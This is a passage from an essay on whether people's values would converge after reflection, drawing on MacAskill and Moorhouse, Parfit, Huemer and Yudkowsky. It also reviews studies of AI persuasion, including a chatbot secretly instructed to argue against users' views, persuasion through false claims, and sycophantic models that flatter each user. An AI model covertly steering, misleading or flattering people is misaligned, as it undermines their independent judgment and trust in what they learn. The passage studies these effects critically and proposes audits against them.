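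Arguments can change weights, as the optimist says, but this doesn't show that they will bring people together. Ana and Ben converged on the factual claim because they agreed about how strongly each study supported it. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence drives two people further apart on a claim exactly when the person who already finds the claim more likely takes the evidence to support it and the other takes it to count against it. Moral arguments often work like this. Suppose a vegetarian and a cattle farmer both learn that some moral theory implies that eating meat is wrong. Both follow the argument correctly, but the vegetarian becomes more confident in the theory and the farmer becomes less confident.

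An AI could show both of them that they can't keep the theory and go on eating meat with a clear conscience. To bring them to the same conclusion, it would also have to persuade them to agree on how far to trust a theory that conflicts with a strong intuition. This is another question of weights, and in Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse include it among the "free parameters" of ethics, the choices that facts and consistency may leave open. They point out that even two utilitarians would still have to agree on what well-being is and which experiences contain the most of it.

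Someone who believes in moral truth can answer that liberty has a correct weight, just as there is a correct figure for how often a coin lands heads, and that good arguments are evidence about that weight. If so, moral argument may be more like the three studies than the two school policies. Bentham's Bulldog expects people with enough philosophical skill to discover some moral truths, much as people with enough skill in biology discover that evolution is true. But biologists could show sceptics fossils, while the vegetarian and the farmer would still have to agree on what would count as comparable evidence in their dispute.

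## Would people who reflect freely end up with the same values?

Even well-informed people who reason clearly could start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting, so thinking for longer might bring their values closer together or further apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people would not end up with the same values, even with superintelligent advisers. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Michael Huemer hoped for more agreement, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would act on whatever agreement emerged.

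### WAM-convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought in August 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how likely it is that most people with power will come to share a moral view that is right about what makes the future good and that motivates them to act. They call this *WAM-convergence*, for widespread, accurate and motivational.

Any one of these can be missing. If everyone sincerely lived by the same mistaken religion, their agreement would be widespread and motivating but not accurate. If everyone correctly believed they should give away most of their money and nobody did, their agreement would be widespread and accurate but not motivating. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to care about doing good, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who gives to the poor only because she likes helping them doesn't qualify, since she would keep giving even if she learned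 that something else was better.

They set the bar very high because they believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two people who agree about almost everything might therefore still think the other's ideal future wastes most of the value it could have had. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect convergence anyway, including people who doubt that there are objective moral truths. Some even thought a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

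### Agreement about means

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and control over one's own life are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement is weak evidence of shared values, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one person believes that only pleasure matters in the end, and another believes that what matters is people getting what they want. Both would cure malaria, since it is hard to enjoy life or get what you want while you are seriously ill.

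Once disease and poverty are gone and technology can reshape minds, the two may want very different things. The first might try to create beings who live in constant bliss and hardly want anything. The second would see little value in that, because such beings would have almost no wishes to satisfy. If both had ranked their priorities at the start, the first hundred might have matched, but their cooperation on those would have told us very little about whether they agreed on the last ones.

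This removes one reason to expect agreement about ultimate values, but it doesn't show that people disagree about them. Some of today's agreement seems to be about ultimate values. For example, nearly everyone thinks a child's agony is bad in itself, not just because it keeps her out of school.

### Walkers who start from the same place

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go. If their paths differ by just one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles.

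Forethought's essay describes reflection as "an at least partially random walk" through possible views. Random walkers separate more slowly than people walking in straight lines, because many of their steps cancel out. Suppose two people's views can move only along a line, and every new argument moves each view one step left or right at random. The typical distance between them is the square root of twice the number of arguments, so they would be about 14 steps apart after 100 arguments and about 141 after 10,000.

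Now suppose that before each random step, both people also move 1% of the way towards a shared point, perhaps because the arguments for one view are slightly better than the arguments for its rivals. After 10,000 arguments they would typically be about 10 steps apart instead of 141, and the gap would not keep growing. Even a weak pull can keep people fairly close together if it acts on all of them for long enough. But if each person is pulled towards a different point, they will stay apart however long they think. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree largely about whether good moral arguments pull everyone towards the same point.

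The two walkers also ignore each other, whereas people in a free society would read one another's books, argue, and sometimes change their minds. That could keep their views close even if there were no moral truth to discover, although some of the closeness would be conformity. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect future people to have many more ways to grow apart. Some might stay much as humans are now, while others enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and redesign the copies. They might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

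### If there are moral truths, and if there aren't

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against WAM-convergence is meant to apply whether or not moral realism is correct. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, people who reflect well might come to believe the same things. But a truth that doesn't depend on human wishes may be very far from what humans want, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that truth to strike most people as weird or even alien.

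People might fail to act on the moral truth. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong always has at least some motivation to avoid it. If so, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to find out what is wrong, much as someone might avoid a lecture on how much they owe to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. Everyone might then learn the truth and ignore it, as many people already agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

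MacAskill and Moorhouse may be too quick to assume that a strange truth will stay strange. They compare persuading someone of an idea that would normally take ages of reflection with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest probably would not have seen the point, but people in Iraq today, where he lived, can understand it easily because they grew up with computers. Schoolchildren now take the abolition of slavery for granted, though Aristotle would have found it bizarre. A strange moral truth could become familiar in the same way if people had enough generations to get used to it before they made any permanent decisions.

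Suppose instead that there are no objective moral truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good from a person's point of view depends on their attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences, and there is no reason to expect that.

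A more sophisticated subjectivist says that what matters is what you *would* prefer after ideal reflection. Such reflection might still lead different people to the same values. But subjectivists reject objective correctness in ethics, so they can't easily claim that there is one objectively correct way to reflect. Each person therefore has to decide how much to trust a first intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle, whether to remove every inconsistency, and how far to let reflection change them. Two people with identical initial beliefs could make these choices differently and end up with different values, without either making a mistake.

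Even people who completely agree on a moral theory might not end up with the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse's two utilitarians both want the future to contain as much pleasure as possible, but they would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which kinds of brains or computers produce it most efficiently. Computers might support a vast range of experiences that no human has had. Suppose one utilitarian wants to fill a galaxy with minds that feel something like the calm after a long swim, and the other prefers something like the climax of a symphony. If there is no fact about which feeling is better, an AI can't resolve their disagreement by discovering one.

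MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that shared human nature wouldn't help much either. They compare relying on it to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an "astronomical haystack". This may be too pessimistic for creatures with similar brains, since both utilitarians could try the two experiences and might well agree. Their argument is more convincing for experiences the utilitarians could have only by becoming very different kinds of minds, because they would then have to decide whether to trust the judgment of the minds they had become.

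### People who reject their ideal values

Someone who learned what she would value after perfect reflection might not want to value it. Joe Carlsmith, whose work on idealized values MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, imagines meeting a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build a world of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it can't explain the appeal to him. It adds that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this other self has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

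It is also hard to say what ideal reflection would include. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods and no bad logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might refuse to read it because she regards it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. The order in which people read books and have experiences may matter too. Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which possible selves to trust, and that they may reject a possible self even if every method of reflection leads to it.

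Many people would probably make that choice without any philosophical argument for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of reflecting on ethics you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Most people would still buy the present. Others might accept advice only within limits, as politicians do when they choose advisers who already share their outlook. An environmentalist could ask a superintelligent AI how best to protect forests without asking whether forests matter as much as she thinks.

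People are free to refuse to follow their ideal selves, and refusing isn't necessarily irrational. If a civilization let everyone decide how far to follow the results of reflection, its members might agree on much less than their ideal selves would.

### Parfit's mountain

Parfit (1942–2017) spent much of his career looking for agreement in ethics. *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the end of his first book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he wrote that non-religious ethics was "at a very early stage". He thought nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree on it as they do on mathematics, so it was not irrational to have high hopes.

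His second book, *On What Matters* (2011), tried to show that three rival traditions were already much closer than they seemed. Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, sets out the argument. Parfit took what he considered the best version of each tradition:

- Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose as universal laws.
- Rule consequentialists should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
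- Contractualists should follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit then argued that these are the same principles. Everyone has a reason to want things to go best, and he thought no competing reason outweighs it, so everyone could rationally choose the principles that make things go best. He also thought it very likely that nobody could reasonably reject them. He compared the three groups to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

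Parfit's argument depends heavily on his claim about reasons. Suppose a principle would make things go best overall but would result in one woman's death. His argument requires that it be rational for her to choose that principle anyway, which many people would deny. The reviewer for Notre Dame objects that Kantians may reject the assumptions Parfit used both to pick their best principle and to connect it with consequentialism. If they do, he has shown only that Kantians who first accepted his views about reasons would agree with consequentialists.

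Baumann grants Parfit's whole argument but objects that even if the three theories always agree on which acts are wrong, they still disagree about *why*. A Kantian might condemn a lie because not everyone could rationally choose a principle permitting it, while a consequentialist might condemn it because such a principle would do more harm. Parfit could combine the theories into one, which he called the Triple Theory, but that would replace the three traditions instead of reconciling them.

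If the three groups agreed about what to do but still disagreed about why, their agreement would be easier to reconcile with Rawls. The fact of oppression is about people who share one comprehensive doctrine, and these groups would still hold three different ones. Their agreement would resemble an overlapping consensus, although Parfit's agreement would cover far more of morality than Rawls's political conception does.

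But Parfit's principles would not settle what the future should be like. People who want to follow the principles that make things go best need to know what "best" means. The two utilitarians with different plans for a galaxy could both accept the Triple Theory and disagree as much as before.

### The spread of liberal values

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues from history instead of theory. It uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that involves treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence. Societies have moved towards it on many issues at once. By Huemer's figures, Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Governments have also abolished slavery and given women the vote.

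Huemer thinks the shift toward liberal values can't be a "random walk", because the changes fit together, have continued in one direction for centuries and have reached nearly every country. He also thinks genes can't explain it, since Americans' attitudes to racial segregation changed within a few decades. He thinks liberal values are true and people have slowly been discovering this. Views about how the Earth was formed have converged in a similar way. Ancient peoples told very different stories about it, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now give the same account.

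If Huemer is right, moral arguments pull people in one direction, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's walkers should end up closer together than a random walk would leave them. But Hopster (*Explaining historical moral convergence*, 2019) argues that the changes weren't independent, so we don't need moral truths to explain why they happened together. Societies developed similar economies and technologies, learned from the same disasters and needed norms that would help strangers cooperate. People also tried to be consistent. For example, Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott, who helped start the American campaign for women's suffrage, met at an anti-slavery convention in 1840 that refused to seat women as delegates.

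The trend may also depend on which centuries we look at. Huemer counts the end of the European empires as moral progress. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, one speaker replies that the West spent about five hundred years building colonies before it gave them up, so an observer in 1750 would have seen the opposite trend. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, attributes most of the change in values to rising wealth. It also expresses doubt that opinions vary less today than they did thousands of years ago. If they don't, values have changed but haven't converged.

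MacAskill and Moorhouse add that we were bound to approve of the trend, since it produced our own values. People with other values might judge it differently. For example, some utilitarians think a world with more happy people is better. If American women had kept averaging at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, so these utilitarians could see smaller families as an enormous loss. The causes of the trend might also disappear. If liberal values spread because industrial economies needed educated workers who were free to change jobs, they may stop spreading once AI does the work.

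Hopster's explanation and Huemer's could both be partly right. The history is evidence that very different societies can come to agree on important moral questions, but not that they will agree on everything. Huemer says nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in his sense, yet ethicists still disagree about a great deal.

### Acting only where people would agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, so the proposal doesn't require everyone to reach the same values. For example, the AI would end malaria if it predicted that almost everyone would want that, but it wouldn't decide what to do with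 distant galaxies if it predicted that people would disagree.

Unlike the solitary walkers, Yudkowsky's people influence one another as they reflect, which makes agreement more likely, though they might still agree on very little. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's main problems. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

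Carlsmith's puzzles apply here too, because the AI's builders would have to decide which kind of extrapolation to use. Even if the predictions were perfect, the agreement would exist only among hypothetical people. Everyone alive might still disagree while the AI acted on what they would have wanted. That could be a good way to run an AI, but it would not mean that the people in a civilization had come to share the same values.

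### Betting on convergence

Moorhouse has since defended some hope of convergence. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he answered readers' questions about the essays, he described a person who wants whatever is truly valuable, doesn't know what that is, and trusts the future to converge on it. He said that he and MacAskill had made this attitude look less tenable, but that it was "not totally doomed". He also described a disagreement that more thinking might not resolve, between people who believe a great future must remain recognisably human and people who believe it must be radically different from anything human.

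One reader of the thread questioned the search for the best possible future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse had compared to sailing to a small, distant island. By their own account, society will probably miss the island, so the reader preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea that should keep moving towards better waters. MacAskill's idea of viatopia partly fits this view, since people can agree that a ship needs repairs without agreeing on where it should go.

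MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless recommend acting as though broad convergence is possible. Their essay compares a world where almost nobody converges with one where many humans, AIs and even aliens do. In the first, the surest way for a person to get a future they value is to gain power. But someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold still has only a ten-millionth. In the second, that person could achieve more by helping humanity survive and reflect well, because many others would then use their power for the same ends. This larger possible gain is a reason to act on the possibility of convergence, but it doesn't make convergence more likely.

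### What failure to converge would mean for Rawls

If people who reflect freely still disagree after AI has corrected their factual errors, Rawls's fact of reasonable pluralism becomes much more secure. This is because even people with perfect information would still face the choices that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, such as how much to trust an intuition.

But WAM-convergence is a much stricter standard than agreement on a comprehensive doctrine. Rawls would count a world of utilitarians as united even if they disagreed about which pleasures to create, but MacAskill and Moorhouse would say that this world had failed to converge. Their argument makes perfect agreement look very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that most free people might one day share a doctrine in Rawls's sense.

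Even if free reflection didn't lead people to the same values, they might still come to share them without force. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a way for values to spread without coercion or persuasion. People who care about the distant future may save more and choose to have more children than people who don't. If their children kept their values, then after enough generations most people might hold those values and own most of the world's wealth.

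## Does AI advice help people reason, or steer them to one answer?

AI advisers can change people's minds by giving them arguments, but in recent experiments false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. If a civilization came to agree on values with AI's help, the agreement alone would not show that people had reasoned their way to it.

A belief formed with help is still a person's own if they can check the reasons themselves, as pupils can in geometry. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person who reconsiders what is important, and would endorse her new values on further reflection, from one whose values drift because of pressure or manipulation. Both would say they had changed their minds, so we have to look at the cause of the change to tell them apart.

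### How easily AI changes minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a political issue, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

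The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

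The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

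When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation would not keep a civilization in agreement for long, but someone who consulted an AI adviser every week might hear the same argument again before the effect faded.

A chatbot could also argue for a position without telling its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups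 used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. A finer, three-question scale detected a slight shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

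The covert campaign achieved so little partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to bring it up, but 40% of the covert group still never saw the argument. Most of the others saw it only in passing, and it had little effect on them either. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

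These results are fairly reassuring about elections, because people rarely discuss elections with chatbots, but less so about a long reflection, in which people would consult AI advisers because they wanted long conversations about values. The 21-point shift is the better guide to what might happen there. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they point out that special training can make a model more persuasive.

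The open conversation made supporters of a basic income less favourable to it and opponents more favourable, with a larger effect on supporters. So an AI could bring two camps closer together by arguing people out of the views they started with, regardless of which camp was right. We can't tell from the size of the shift whether people on both sides were hearing good arguments for the first time or would have given way to any fluent opponent.

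### Would false reasons have worked as well?

A good argument should be harder to make for a false conclusion than for a true one. When evidence persuades a woman that a medicine is safe, she probably would not have been persuaded had the medicine been killing people, because the evidence would have been different. But if her adviser could have convinced her whether or not the medicine was safe, we can't learn anything about the medicine from her agreement.

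Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations and found that persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

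The researchers did not assign false claims to conversations at random, so this evidence is weaker than their comparison between the AI and the debaters. The false claims may, for example, have been mostly minor slips in otherwise sound arguments. But nothing in the results suggests that saying false things made a persuader less effective.

Agreement with an AI adviser is evidence for a moral conclusion only if the adviser is more likely to persuade people when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose the adviser can win over 48% of opponents whether its conclusion is true or false. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees it win someone over should multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by 48/48, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. If the adviser could still win over 48% when its conclusion was true but only 12% when it was false, the observer should multiply the odds by 48/12,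 or 4, which would raise their confidence from 50% to 80%.

If the same adviser persuaded a billion people, their agreement would be closer to one piece of evidence than to a billion, because they would all have heard roughly the same arguments from the same source.

Truthfulness alone doesn't solve the problem either. An adviser who wanted people to oppose assisted dying could describe every documented case of abuse and leave out the patients who died as they had wished. Each statement would be true, and an adviser on the other side could do the same with different facts. People need an adviser who also tells them the facts that count against its conclusion.

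Researchers could run the full test on factual questions, but not on moral ones unless they already knew the answers. If an AI can convince people that a bridge is dangerous just as easily when the bridge is safe, we should not take its success in arguing about justice as a sign that it is right.

### A mediator instead of an advocate

An AI can also help people agree without taking a side itself. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, built by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

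*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI mediation system works. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. The group sees the winning drafts, votes on them and writes criticisms. The system then produces revised statements, and the group votes again.

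More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Participants were also less divided on the issues afterward. The revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their numbers would suggest, so the majority view didn't simply prevail. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample.

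People have more control here than when an AI argues with them, because they supply the opinions and can reject the result. But the system selects statements people will endorse, which may not be the ones supported by the best reasons. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left the quality of people's information out of the original design. If all five members of a group believed the same false statistic, the system could base their agreement on it.

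They also warn that with much larger groups, a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. For example, a million people might endorse the statement that young people deserve a say in their future and still disagree about whether a 16-year-old should vote.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises objections from critics. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choices about what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

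The participants also never talk to each other. They read the AI's summary of what they have in common, so they may never hear the argument that would have changed their minds, or learn why a neighbour cares about the question. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Some people may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it.

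A later experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), used AI only to prepare people for discussion with each other. The topics were facial recognition, work requirements for public health insurance and funding for public broadcasting. In groups that had prepared with the AI, discussion narrowed the distance between the most extreme opinions by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in two other conditions. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from talking to other people. The researchers say the changes that followed AI-guided reflection could have come from people weighing other perspectives or from the AI steering them.

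### When everyone asks the same few models

AI advice can make people's views more alike, even without any attempt to persuade them, if many of them lean towards a model's usual answers. Suppose five people rate their agreement with a moral claim at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. They all consult the same model, whose usual answer amounts to a 60, and each month they move a fifth of the way towards 60. After one month they are at 20, 36, 52, 68 and 84. After ten months they are all between about 55 and 63. Their views have converged without any of them winning an argument, and there may be no particular reason why the model's usual answer is 60.

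The numbers are invented, but there is good evidence that models share strong defaults. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had models from five companies write essays on the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates. Several invited writers had already answered each question. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

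One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should maintain the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. The others wrote about subjects such as advertising, religious purification and how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

The five models reached the same sensible answer, which we might take as a good sign if they were five careful people, but they left out many points that people had thought worth making. When Kim and colleagues asked for as much variety as possible, a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Even together, the five models missed about a third of the arguments that only one human writer had made, and those include the views that a minority would most need others to hear.

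Some of this uniformity passes into what people write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with an AI produced less varied essays as a group, and Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), which covers 1,290 writing sessions, some people wrote with an AI assistant that took a positive view and others with one that took a critical view. People with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone, and their topics differed according to which assistant they had.

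The effect may extend to the position people take. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let about half of them use an AI. Essays that stayed neutral were nearly 70% more common among heavy AI users. However, these users had chosen to rely on the AI, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to do so.

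The researchers' other test avoids that problem. They gave models from three companies 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's feedback, and asked for revisions. The students' own revisions had been small and had changed the essays in different ways. The models all made larger changes, which moved the essays in the same direction. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

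Many people don't look closely at what AI writes for them, though a careful writer would notice that her essay now said the opposite of what she meant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs on political questions and could edit them until they matched their own opinions. They changed the text only 23% of the time, and most of those changes were small, though some of the paragraphs may already have fitted well.

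These studies measured what people wrote, not what they believed, and someone can submit a neutral essay while keeping a strong opinion. But public discussion consists largely of writing, so if everyone's writing moves towards the same cautious, neutral position, readers may conclude that hardly anyone disagrees.

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) considers a more hopeful interpretation. Rawls wanted people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or religion. A language model has no class or religion, and it has learned from the writing of all kinds of people, so its judgments might be impartial in a similar way. But Neuman also warns that a model may seem wise only because its developers trained it to acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise, and that a single moderate answer can hide the fact that people hold several incompatible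 views.

### An adviser that always agrees

A sycophantic model, which confirms whatever each user already thinks, leaves people as far apart as before and may make each side more certain. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) traces sycophancy to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. People often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't.

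Suppose a vegetarian and a cattle farmer each ask a flattering model whether it is wrong to eat meat. The vegetarian gets an answer praising her for recognizing that the custom is cruel, and the farmer gets one praising him for understanding animals better than his critics do. Neither user hears the other's view, and each may now believe that an intelligent and impartial adviser agrees with them. Someone who studied all of the model's answers might still think it represented both views fairly.

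Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI advice should be judged by whether disagreement stays visible within each conversation. They want a model to point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable views, and to change its position only when the user gives it a new reason, not when the user repeats a point or gets annoyed. In their small test of two models from 2024 and 2025, both tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for doing so.

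Flattery can also make people less willing to settle their differences. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI took their side were less inclined to repair the relationship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used flattering AI found talking to other people less rewarding over time. People who reflect together have to put up with being contradicted, and a flattering adviser would give them less practice at it.

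Whether people converge depends partly on how companies set up their AI products. In the mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers who share one AI settle on a single norm, while writers with personalised AIs can settle on separate ones. The model covers only language, but opinions might follow the same pattern. A personalised adviser could protect variety, but perhaps only by telling people what they want to hear.

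The two effects could also occur together. The vegetarian and the farmer might keep their opposite conclusions but start defending them with the same phrases and the same few arguments.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Its reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It says Claude should favour approaches that avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

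The constitution also limits how Claude may persuade people. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or mislead people through selective emphasis, which would rule out the one-sided adviser on assisted dying. It may not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy either. This rule matters because an AI that answered every moral question by saying there was much to consider on both sides would also push its users towards one position.

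OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar aims. The company's models should be truthful, objective and not sycophantic unless someone explicitly asks for something else. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Velez and colleagues used hidden instructions of this kind in their experiment. But businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can tell them to argue from a particular point of view, within OpenAI's safety rules.

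Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave that way. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic avoids some hard questions in its document, such as what happens if Claude's loyalty to the company conflicts with its commitment to helping people trust what they learn. The companies can also rewrite these documents, so by Pettit's standard, people who rely on such promises to keep their thinking independent still depend on the companies' goodwill.

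### Checking an agreement that AI helped to produce

Since people can't reliably notice when an AI is steering them, they would need checks that don't depend on noticing. One is to consult several AI advisers whose developers trained them differently. Suppose three advisers each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. All three would be wrong on only 0.8% of questions if their mistakes were independent, but on 20% if they always made the same mistakes, in which case consulting more than one would add nothing.

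Kim and colleagues found that five companies' models gave much the same arguments, which suggests that choosing advisers from different companies isn't enough to get a range of views. The companies train on similar texts and reward similar answers. Advisers might differ more if they learned from different collections of writing and people from different moral traditions rated their answers. Researchers could then give them factual questions with known answers to see whether they still made the same mistakes as one another.

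Disclosure would also help, by giving people a reason to look for the other side, but telling them that they are talking to an AI, or that it is meant to persuade them, may not protect them much. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people easily recognised that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and it still moved them by 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

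It would be more useful for companies to disclose the instructions they give their models and let outsiders test the models. As Velez and colleagues note, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says. An auditor could ask a model the same thousand moral questions every week and look for sudden changes. This would catch a company that started to push a doctrine, but it could miss a slant present from the start. To find that, the auditor would have to compare the model's answers with the range of answers people give, as Kim and colleagues did.

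The most direct test is whether people keep a view after hearing the best case against it. If 90% of a population agreed with a moral doctrine after years of AI advice, a random sample could spend several hours with an equally capable AI that argues for the strongest alternative. The two AIs should have equal time and write at the same speed, since speed accounted for much of the AI's advantage over human debaters. If only 50% of the sample still agreed with the doctrine six months later, the original 90% agreement would have depended a lot on which side the AI argued for.

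The people who changed their minds might also have been steered, so the sample should hear a reply from the other side too, with some people hearing the two sides in the opposite order. If the share who agree depends on which AI spoke last, people are mostly following the latest speaker. If the share ends up about the same in either order, we have better reason to think the agreement is their own.

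## Would the reflection, or the agreement after it, have to be enforced?

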